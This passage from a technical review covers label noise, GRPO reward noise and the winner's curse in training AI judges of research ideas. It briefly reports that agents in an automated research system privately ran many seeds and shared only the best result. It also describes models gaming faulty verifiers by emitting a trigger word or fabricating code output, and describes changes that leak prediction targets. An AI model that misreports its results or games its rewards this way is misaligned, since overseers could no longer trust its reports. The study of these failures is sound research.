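independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand results from one codebase are worth about 10 independent ones, and no further number of them could be worth more than that. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested a judge on 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from 40 tasks, or 25 pairs per task. At the same assumed correlation, these would be worth about 290 independent pairs. Foster and colleagues also dropped pairs with nearly equal scores so that run-to-run noise would not decide the label. That makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than the choices a research team faces.

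### Learning to judge new ideas

The 740 pairs are only the examination. Learning requires more data because the judge has to work out which properties of an idea matter, and by how much. Suppose it describes each idea pair by k features, such as whether a change affects the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) or adds parameters, and predicts the gap as a weighted sum of them. With N independent pairs of runs, ordinary least squares predicts the gap in a new pair with a mean squared error of about k · 2σ²/(N − k). The judge beats an expert whose forecasts miss by t when this error falls below t², which happens when

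> N > k(1 + n₀)

where n₀ is again the number of pairs of runs that the expert's opinion is worth. With 100 features, the judge needs about 230 results to beat an expert who is unsure by 0.01, and about 3,300 to beat one who is unsure by 0.002. With 1,000 features, it needs ten times as many.

More data will help only as far as the features describe what matters. If the best possible weighted sum still misses the true gaps by 0.0015, the number of results needed rises from 3,300 to about 7,500. If it misses by more than 0.002, no amount of data will let this judge beat the more certain expert.

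Language models start with prior knowledge, so they can learn from fewer results than a regression with as many features. How much they improve depends heavily on the starting model. Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same 6,000 pairs. GPT-4.1 improved from 51.9% to 77%, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45% to 53.7%. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of the field. GPT-4.1 may therefore have learned more about how to use its existing knowledge than about the ideas themselves.

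Wang and colleagues tested the value of prior knowledge more directly. They put past results from a research setup into the prompt of Claude Opus 5, without changing its weights, and asked it to predict the gains from changes it had not seen. They compared these predictions with those of the same model without the results, and with those of two statistical methods that used the results but no other knowledge of machine learning. The first method, ridge regression, fits a weighted sum of features while keeping the coefficients small. The second, nearest neighbours, uses the gains of the most similar past changes. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains.

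| Research setup | Past results | Model without results | Ridge regression | Nearest neighbours | Model with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Distillation for mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining, 100 million weights | 320 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
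| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The model given results did best in every setup. With only 34 results, neither statistical method beat the model's prior knowledge, but the model given those results clearly did. The weighted average predicts this, since a few results can improve a reasonable prior long before there are enough to replace it. The setups differ too much for the table to show how accuracy grows with the number of results. Wang and colleagues didn't test human experts, so the improvement is over the model's own prior.

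*AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of how well agents improve training data, reports a similar pattern within single projects. Two models predicted each score before seeing it, and their forecasts became more accurate after the first few evaluations. Some of that improvement may be easy, since each new score is likely to be near the last one.

### Whether lessons carry over

A judge that has learned from one team's experiments may be used to predict the results of another's. Wang and colleagues used 244 results from four pretraining codebases to predict the outcomes of 71 changes in a fifth, with each of five codebases in turn as the target. The model's average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without the results to 0.73 with them. It rose for all five targets, although the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero for only three. Nearest neighbours and ridge regression, the statistical methods,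 reached only 0.36 and 0.25, much worse than the model did without any results.

Past results can mislead, as they did for a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer. Most similar changes had helped in the other codebases, so nearest neighbours predicted a gain of 0.018. But the fifth codebase already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any past results, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035, perhaps because the codebase description showed what the change would replace.

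Applying what a model has learned to another field is harder still. Mule and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on language benchmarks. It scored 77.1% on these, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. On benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, both scored about 46%. A model got credit only if it picked the winner with the ideas in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The second test was also harder because it included close pairs that the first had left out, and GPT-5's score fell too. But the trained model lost its whole lead, which suggests that much of what it had learned applied only to language tasks.

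### Experience as a stock that loses value

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut compares research taste to capital. People and teams build it up by observing experiments, their own or other people's, and differ in how much they learn from each one. It loses value as they forget and as the field moves on, because intuitions about old methods apply less well to new ones. Sourbut thinks that broad habits such as open-mindedness and careful planning carry over between fields, but that knowing which experiments are promising takes experience in the field itself.

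A simple equation makes the consequences clearer. If a team observes x experiments a year, gains e from each and loses a share δ of its stock every year, the stock S changes at the rate

dS/dt = ex − δS

and settles at ex/δ. Doubling the number of experiments or the learning from each one doubles the eventual stock, and a field that moves twice as fast halves it. If a result loses half its value every two years, even an archive that has grown steadily for decades is worth only as much as 2.9 years of fresh results.

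Sourbut concludes that hard thinking can't replace experiments for long. If reasoning about experiments meant producing more proposals and picking the best, its returns would fall quickly. If the proposals' true effects were normally distributed and the researcher always recognized the best one, the best of 10 would be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 would be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Sourbut acknowledges that real reasoning does better, because a researcher can refine earlier proposals instead of starting over.

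In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, explains why people gain research experience slowly. He says feedback on the design of an experiment may take hours or days, while feedback on whether a research idea was good can take months. At two projects a year, a researcher would see how 40 projects turned out in a 20-year career. One small experiment every working day would give about 5,000 results over the same period, so judgment about small experiments should develop much earlier. To learn faster, Nanda recommends predicting results before seeing them, reviewing what went wrong, and learning from mentors and papers.

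Models can avoid much of this delay by learning from other people's results. In an exchange with Sourbut, another commenter argued that models could gather more relevant experience in under a year than a human expert does in a career. If each advance took 1,000 experiments, a human might see 10, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000 because its copies share their observations. Sourbut replied that human colleagues also learn from one another, though some information is lost, and that much of the public record is already behind the research frontier.

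The machine's advantage depends on how much the 1,000 experiments have in common. If their lessons for the next advance have a correlation of 0.1, the human's 10 experiments are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones and the machine's 1,000 to 9.9, so a hundredfold lead in data shrinks to less than twofold. If the correlation is 0.01, the human has the equivalent of 9.2 independent experiments and the machine 91, about a tenfold lead. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for research ideas. More varied experiments would lower it, which is a reason to collect results from many codebases even if each contributes only a few.

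Giving models access to papers has helped less than one might expect. On 600 of Wen and colleagues' test pairs, abstracts of relevant papers lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42% to 38.8%, while summaries of the full papers raised it to 53%. The large improvement came only after training on outcomes. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) cites more encouraging work by Jansen and colleagues, which shows that theories distilled from the literature predict later results better than a model's built-in knowledge does. Nanda warns that papers are also a biased sample, because failed ideas are less likely to appear in them. Internal records of experiments can include the failures, but outsiders rarely see these records.

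It's harder to say how quickly a model's judgment loses value. Tong and colleagues trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024 and tested them on papers from 2025. Judges based on two Qwen3 models did at least as well on the new papers as on the older test set. Those based on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights lost 7 to 8 points, but the same models without this training also lost 2 to 4. One year is a short test. These judges also predicted citations, which may keep following the same patterns after the best way to train a model has changed.

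## Learning from wrong labels and noisy rewards

The estimate of about 740 idea pairs to show a judge's 5-point lead over an expert is based on the assumption that every pair is labeled with the right winner, but labels from single training runs are sometimes wrong. The flip rate, f, is the share of idea pairs in which the worse idea is recorded as the winner. The harm depends on both f and which pairs are mislabeled.

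### Kinds of flips

A random flip has the same probability for every label, such as one in five. The probability of a class-dependent flip depends on the true answer. For example, if each label records whether an idea beat the old recipe, bugs might turn 30% of real improvements into recorded failures, while luck turns only 5% of useless ideas into recorded successes. The probability of an example-dependent flip depends on features of the ideas themselves, such as how close they are in quality or how hard they are to code. According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), most work on noise-resistant training losses covers only random and class-dependent flips.

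### What random flips cost

Suppose a judge picks the truly better idea with probability a. The judge matches the recorded winner when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − 2f)a

When two judges take the same test, the f added to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so a true gap of g becomes (1 − 2f)g. With f = 0.2, a judge who is right 65% of the time scores 59%, and an expert who is right 60% of the time scores 56%. The flips don't change how often the two disagree, so the difference between their scores stays about as variable as before. The number of pairs needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so flips multiply that number by about 1/(1 − 2f)².

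| Flip rate | Measured gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 740 |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 1,160 |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 2,060 |
| 0.3 | 2 points | 4,640 |
| 0.4 | 1 point | 18,550 |

At a flip rate of 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, and no number of pairs is enough.

The same factor applies to learning. *CCMN* (2021) credits Dana Angluin and Philip Laird with the random-flip model, which they analysed in 1988. Their learner has N candidate rules and chooses the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A perfect rule disagrees with a share f of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a share ε of examples disagrees with f + (1 − 2f)ε. To end up with an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

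> m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2f)²)

labels. With 1,000 candidate rules, a flip rate of 0.2 and a target error of 10%, about 5,900 labels give 95% confidence.

This guarantee assumes that the flips are independent of the examples and of each other, that f is below one half, and that a correct rule is among the candidates. It also assumes the learner can compare all the rules, which is rarely practical. Most training minimizes a smooth loss instead. In 2008, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that random flips can make some simple models trained this way no more accurate than guessing.

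In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues found a way to correct the loss itself. For random flips, their formula, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates, becomes

> corrected loss = [(1 − f) × loss if the label is right − f × loss if the label is wrong] / (1 − 2f)

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong (f = 0.2) and a judge gives the better idea an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if the label is right, and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if it is wrong. The corrected values are −0.24 and 2.07. Since the label is right 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07, or 0.22, the same as with a clean label. But the two values are now 2.31 apart instead of 1.39, so the training signal varies more. The correction removes the bias but does not reduce the amount of data needed.

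It also requires the flip rates. If flips are random, a team can estimate the flip rate f by repeating some comparisons, because two independent results for a pair disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). A disagreement rate of 32% would imply a flip rate of 0.2. Repeating comparisons won't reveal errors caused by a bug that the runs share. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) instead bounds the rates using the noisy labels alone. If some kind of change is recorded as succeeding only 4% of the time, then at most 4% of useless ideas can be wrongly recorded as successes.

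Class-dependent flips are less of a problem for ranking than for yes-or-no decisions. In the example with 30% false failures and 5% false successes, an idea with a true success probability of p has a recorded success probability of 0.05 + 0.65p. This rises with p, so a judge trained on the noisy labels can still rank ideas correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point and notes that the difficulty is choosing the threshold. In the example, an idea with a 50% chance of success would get a prediction of 37.5%, and a team that funded ideas predicted at 50% or higher would reject it.

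### Near ties and favored kinds of ideas

Run-to-run noise causes example-dependent label flips, since it is much more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one. These flips do less harm than random flips at the same rate because they mostly affect pairs where the choice matters little. If true effects are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the noise in one run has standard deviation σ, the flip rate across random pairs is arctan(σ/s)/π. It reaches 0.2 when σ is about 73% of s. A team that always chose the recorded winner would then get 81% of the possible gain over choosing at random, compared with 60% if the same share of labels were flipped at random.

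Learning to tell nearly equal ideas apart still takes many labels. For the gap of 0.002 in the earlier example, where single runs picked the worse idea 43% of the time, the factor 1/(1 − 2f)² is about 50. This is a reason to drop close pairs from training, or give them less weight, unless the small differences add up to something the team needs.

Flips that favor one kind of idea are much worse than random flips. Suppose each pair contains a simple idea and a complicated one, and the complicated idea is better 60% of the time. In 30% of the experiments, a bug makes the complicated idea lose. It then wins only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the recorded comparisons, so a judge trained on these labels learns to prefer simple ideas. The bug flips only 18% of the labels. If 20% had been flipped at random, the complicated ideas would still have won 56% of the comparisons, and the judge would have correctly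 learned to prefer them.

More data from the same source makes this judge more confident in the wrong rule. Small experiments that favor ideas suited to small models would have the same effect. To correct for this, the team would need to carefully check a sample of each kind of idea to learn its flip rate.

### How GRPO enlarges noise

In reinforcement learning, noise affects the size of the updates as well as their direction, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The gains of the four ideas in the earlier GRPO example had a standard deviation of about 3.8 thousandths. If the run-to-run noise were 8 thousandths, the gains of four equally good ideas would usually have a standard deviation above 3.8 thousandths, yet training would still make the model more likely to propose ideas like the one with the highest measured gain.

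*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the problem by splitting each reward into a true value and noise. If the true values in a group have variance s² and the noise has variance σ², the group's variance is about s² + σ². After the division, the advantages have a variance of 1 in every group, and the share that reflects real differences is

s² / (s² + σ²)

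When the noise in measured rewards has a standard deviation of 0.008, true effects account for 86% of the reward variance in a group where their standard deviation is 0.02, and 6% in a group where it is 0.002. GRPO gives both groups equal weight because it divides each group's centered rewards by their standard deviation. Without that division, the more informative group's centered rewards would have almost seven times the variance of the other group's.

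*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a gap of 0.00002 produces the same update as a gap of 0.02. For larger groups, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

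*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that dropping the division helped when a learned model scored each piece of writing on a continuous scale. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. Dropping the division made little difference on mathematics, where every answer was either right or wrong.

Dividing by each group's spread isn't always harmful with continuous rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training recommendation models on votes averaged over many people. With this scaling, a list matching one person's choice could get the same advantage as a list matching everyone's. One run became unstable after about 850 steps, and scaling by the spread of the whole batch avoided this. But with another model and a limit on answer length, scaling by group worked better.

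In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO on real experimental outcomes by training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the probability that disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which favors honest probabilities on average.

GRPO's division breaks this property. Suppose the true probability is 80%, and the model samples predictions of 80% and 90%. If the effect occurs, the 90% prediction scores better by 0.12, and if it doesn't, it scores worse by 0.69. On average, the 80% prediction scores better by 0.04. But after GRPO divides by the spread in a group of two, the 90% prediction gets +1 when the effect occurs and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of +0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward more and more extreme predictions.

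The trained model's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points with standard GRPO, and by less than 4 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, because the extreme predictions were usually on the right side of 50%. The larger error would matter to a team that used the probabilities to decide which experiments to fund.

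*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how two popular variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and neither do Lin and colleagues when they train on research results. DAPO discards groups in which every answer has the same reward. That works for right-or-wrong answers, but measured losses are almost never exactly equal, so DAPO would keep a group of equally good ideas and train on the noise in their losses.

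### Does noise slow learning or change its result?

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or programming problems, where a program called a verifier checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can start with a nearly perfect verifier and add errors on purpose. Two papers from early 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that noise mainly affects the speed of learning. They summarize a verifier by

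> J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

which is the probability that a correct answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. For random flips, J equals 1 − 2f. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever reward both kinds of answers receive, so the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is J/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

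dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At zero, the model drifts without improving.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs for each noise level. They drew the errors independently for each answer. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

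| J | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is large. The evidence that noise affects only the speed of learning is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

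In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) kept the verifier unchanged and put wrong answers in the answer key. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that work's data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

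They then made half the answers wrong and tried five algorithms intended to improve on GRPO. All five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO trained on the noisy data. One of them corrects the updates for known error rates, much like Natarajan's corrected loss, and failed even when given the true rates.

Zhu and Kang found that naturally occurring mistakes did similar damage. In a sample of 600 exercises on writing database queries, they found and corrected errors in 62% of the answers. Models trained on the corrected exercises scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals.

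### Why the results differ

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and attributes most of the disagreement to the kind of noise. Rad and colleagues drew new errors each time the verifier scored an answer, so correct answers still earned more reward over many attempts. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, so every time the problem came up, the model earned a reward for repeating a mistake it was already likely to make.

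The equation for J is consistent with both results if it applies to each problem separately. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer never earns the reward and a common mistake often does, so J is negative for that problem. The average of J over the whole dataset can be well above zero even when J is negative for some problems.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested the explanation in a single setup. They replaced some correct answers either with the model's own mistakes or with strings it would almost never produce. When the answer is such a string, every attempt earns zero, which wastes computation but doesn't reward a mistake. With 10% of the answers replaced, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with the strings and 38.2% with the model's own mistakes. With 90% replaced, the scores were 36.2%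 and 21.7%, the latter below the untrained model's 24.8%. With 50% replaced, though, the scores were almost the same, 36.1% and 35.5%.

The kind of noise therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one model still learned well with 40% of the rewards flipped at random, while another collapsed at 30%. At 30%, J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random noise can also lower the final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves this for a version of GRPO that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Noise weakens the reward signal, so the penalty balances it sooner. Rad and colleagues derive the same effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used.

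The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes reversed the test results for an entire group of programs. This reverses every advantage in the group, so if the probability of a reversal is p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of clean training, though the 95% interval included a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing the results of individual programs did more damage in their tests. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. Experimental noise is closer to the individual kind, since chance affects each run separately.

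A verifier's initial error rate can also be a poor predictor of how much it will harm training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code with made-up output, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Such an error can do harm even if it is rare at first, because training makes the model produce more of whatever triggers it. Wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format only delayed learning, since the model could switch to another format.

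### What carries over to research results

A measured gain is a number with noise added, so it has no direct equivalent of a flipped reward. If the noise averages to zero and GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, the average update points in the right direction however large the noise is, with no sudden change like the one at J = 0. The noise multiplies the number of results needed by roughly 1 + σ²/s², where σ is the size of the noise and s is the spread of true effects. That factor is 2 if σ equals s and 17 if σ is four times s. A bias toward one kind of idea doesn't average out, so it can still reverse what the model learns.

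Slower learning is a bigger problem in research than in mathematics. Rad and colleagues' verifier scored about 164,000 answers in a single training run, and checking a short program costs very little. The modest training programme that Lin and colleagues priced at over $16 million would produce only 25,600 results. If noise doubled the number of steps, as the theory predicts for J = 0.5, the cost would exceed $32 million. It may be higher still, because the theory assumes enough answers for chance variation to average out. With few results, the number required grows in proportion to 1/J², so it would quadruple.

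In an archive of past experiments, each wrong label stays the same every time the model trains on it. If the errors are unrelated to the ideas, the model can still average over many different pairs, as in Angluin and Laird's analysis. Repeating the same pairs adds no new evidence, and the model may start to memorize the wrong labels.

Run-to-run noise is unrelated to what the model already believes, which makes it less dangerous than Zhu and Kang's wrong answers. But one of the more successful remedies from mathematics may not suit research. Yang and colleagues replaced a suspicious label with the model's most common answer once that answer had become stable and more frequent. When half of the labels had been replaced by the model's own mistakes, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9%. The majority answer is useful evidence in mathematics because a model can often work out the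 right answer to a problem. With experiments, the same method could overwrite the surprising results that make outcome-based training worthwhile.

The research equivalent of the "python" trigger is a change that accidentally lets a model see the text it has to predict. Such a change would lower the measured loss every time, and a system rewarded for low loss would learn to propose more changes like it. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues could prevent collapse only by using a correct verifier on every second training step. For research ideas, the closest thing to a correct verifier is a carefully checked run at the target scale, and small experiments are supposed to avoid the expense of such runs.

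## Why the best-looking results overstate their gains

Selection can distort results even when every experiment is sound and its noise averages to zero. A team that tests many ideas usually cares most about the one with the best result. That idea is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so its measured gain tends to exceed its true effect. This tendency, called the winner's curse, affects any program that keeps whatever scored best and any judge that learns from what the program kept.

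### The best of several noisy results

Suppose a team tests K ideas once each. Their true effects are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and each result adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the results have a total spread of √(s² + σ²). Let κ be the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The best result is then, on average,

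μ + κ√(s² + σ²)

Only part of this lead over the average is real. The covariance between true effects and results is s², and the variance of the results is s² + σ², so each extra unit of measured gain predicts only

> h² = s² / (s² + σ²)

units of true gain. The winner's true effect therefore averages μ + h²κ√(s² + σ²), and the rest of its lead is luck.

If a team tests 16 ideas whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the measured results have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 results is typically 1.77 standard deviations above average, so the winner looks 2.5 better than the average idea. Half of the variance is real, so the winner is really 1.25 better. The noise also reduces the team's true gain, because with perfect measurements it would have picked an idea 1.77 better than average.

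| Ideas tested | True spread | Noise | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.34 | 0.20 |

Testing more ideas raises the best-looking idea's measured lead and true lead over the average in the same proportion. When the ideas are nearly equal, even the best-looking of 1,000 is hardly better than average. For example, if the noise in validation loss is 0.008 and the true spread between ideas is 0.002, the best-looking of 16 ideas appears 0.015 better than average but is only 0.0009 better.

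The extreme case is to run one idea with many seeds and record only the best run. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, reports that agents in the Automated Alignment Researcher system privately ran many seeds of a method and shared only the best finding. With noise of 0.008, the best of 16 seeds would show an average gain of 0.014 even if the method changed nothing.

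Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example with three equally good options, each estimated with noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The excess falls as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is then picked more often. Smith and Winkler first calculated an excess of 0.22 for true values 1 apart, but corrected it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), even though the best option is picked 73% of the time in that case. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the same bias in online experiments, where companies test new features on some of their users and launch the ones that do well.

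### A search program with a hidden answer key

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in a search program whose true gains they could check. A Qwen language model tried to improve the short instruction it received before each task. In each round it saw the current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program scored them on a fixed selection set of questions and adopted the best version if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages to a bank by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

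For each task, Hu and Tang also set aside 600 questions to compute a held-out score, meaning a score on data or runs not used to choose the candidate. In some runs they scored every proposal on these questions, including the rejected ones. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, at least three quarters of first-round rewrites did. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger or newer proposers did little better.

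When most proposed changes are harmful, a rule that adopts any change with a better score will adopt some harmful ones. A change whose true effect is a loss of one standard deviation of the noise will still beat the current version 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will average 0.5 standard deviations.

To test the formula for h², Hu and Tang divided the held-out questions into two parts, chose each round's winner on one and measured it on the other. When they used 16 questions to choose, the winner's true lead over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, or by 3.4 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of effects. The normal curve did worse because a few rewrites were disastrous, and its tails are too thin to allow for them.

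They then ran a study with a written plan fixed in advance and eight runs per setting. The table shows how far the program's final selection-set score exceeded its held-out accuracy, along with the true gain over the starting instruction, both in percentage points.

| Model and task | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
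| 1.5 billion weights, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion weights, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion weights, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so someone reading a log of the run would have seen steady progress that wasn't real. Using more questions produced clearly better instructions only on TREC.

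A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same bias when it started from an instruction that already worked well. In the four planned runs with 16 questions, its selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, where the true gain was 19.2, and by 18.8 on Banking77, where the true gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the validation gain and the true gain were within 3 points of each other. But each proposal used more of the budget, so GEPA tried far fewer of them and the true gain did not grow.

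All of these programs edited instructions, and most of the noise came from the small number of test questions. Changes to a training recipe also add noise from random seeds, so the excess gains may differ in size from those measured here. But the formula depends only on the ratio of noise to true spread, and it predicted the average excess well in the cases it describes. For changes adopted in the first round with 16 questions, selection-set gains exceeded held-out gains by 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. Its predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

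### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before adopting anything. If noise and true effects are normally distributed and independent, the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the winner only when its measured gain exceeds

−μσ² / s²

where μ is now the average effect of a proposal compared with the current version. If proposals lower accuracy by 2 points on average, and the noise has four times the variance of the true effects, the bar is 8 points. Greedy acceptance, with a bar of zero, is right only if the average proposal is harmless.

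Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. Under the first, they estimated μ and s from pilot runs and applied a version of this formula. Under the second, select-then-confirm, they chose a winner on half of the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Under the third, they adopted only changes that passed McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired answers, at the 5% level.

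None of the alternative rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the rule based on pilot runs ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance on average (95% interval for the difference, −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower. On TREC, the significance test ended 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 points lower with the larger one. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted 2 changes, while the greedy rule accepted 22. Many of the changes it rejected were large, real improvements to a poor starting instruction.

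Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it looks when the program reuses its questions. An instruction that won by luck keeps its score, and the next version has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes adopted later in a run were 5.2 points too high, while the theory predicts 9.7 for fresh questions. Lock-in could also block real improvements, but drawing new questions each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with only three runs.

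Greedy acceptance can thus choose instructions about as well as more careful rules but still produce badly inflated scores. The inflation is tolerable if the team only wants the final instruction, but it is a problem if the scores become training data.

### What a judge learns from winners

Suppose a judge of research ideas trains only on records of winners, each the best measured of 16 ideas, and the measurement noise is as large as the spread in the ideas' true effects. It will learn that good ideas beat the average by 2.5 times that spread, when they really beat it by 1.25 times. A team that relied on these forecasts would approve ideas that cost more than they return. Companies face a similar problem when they add up the measured gains of the features they launched. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, shows that such totals can greatly overstate what a product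 group achieved and distort how the company divides its resources.

The judge will also look for features that the winners share, and some of these will be coincidences. If all ideas were equally good and each of 50 features applied to a random half of them, about three of the features would appear in at least eight of ten winners by chance. The judge might credit those features with the success. With a hundred winners from separate contests, a feature would almost never appear in 80 or more by chance.

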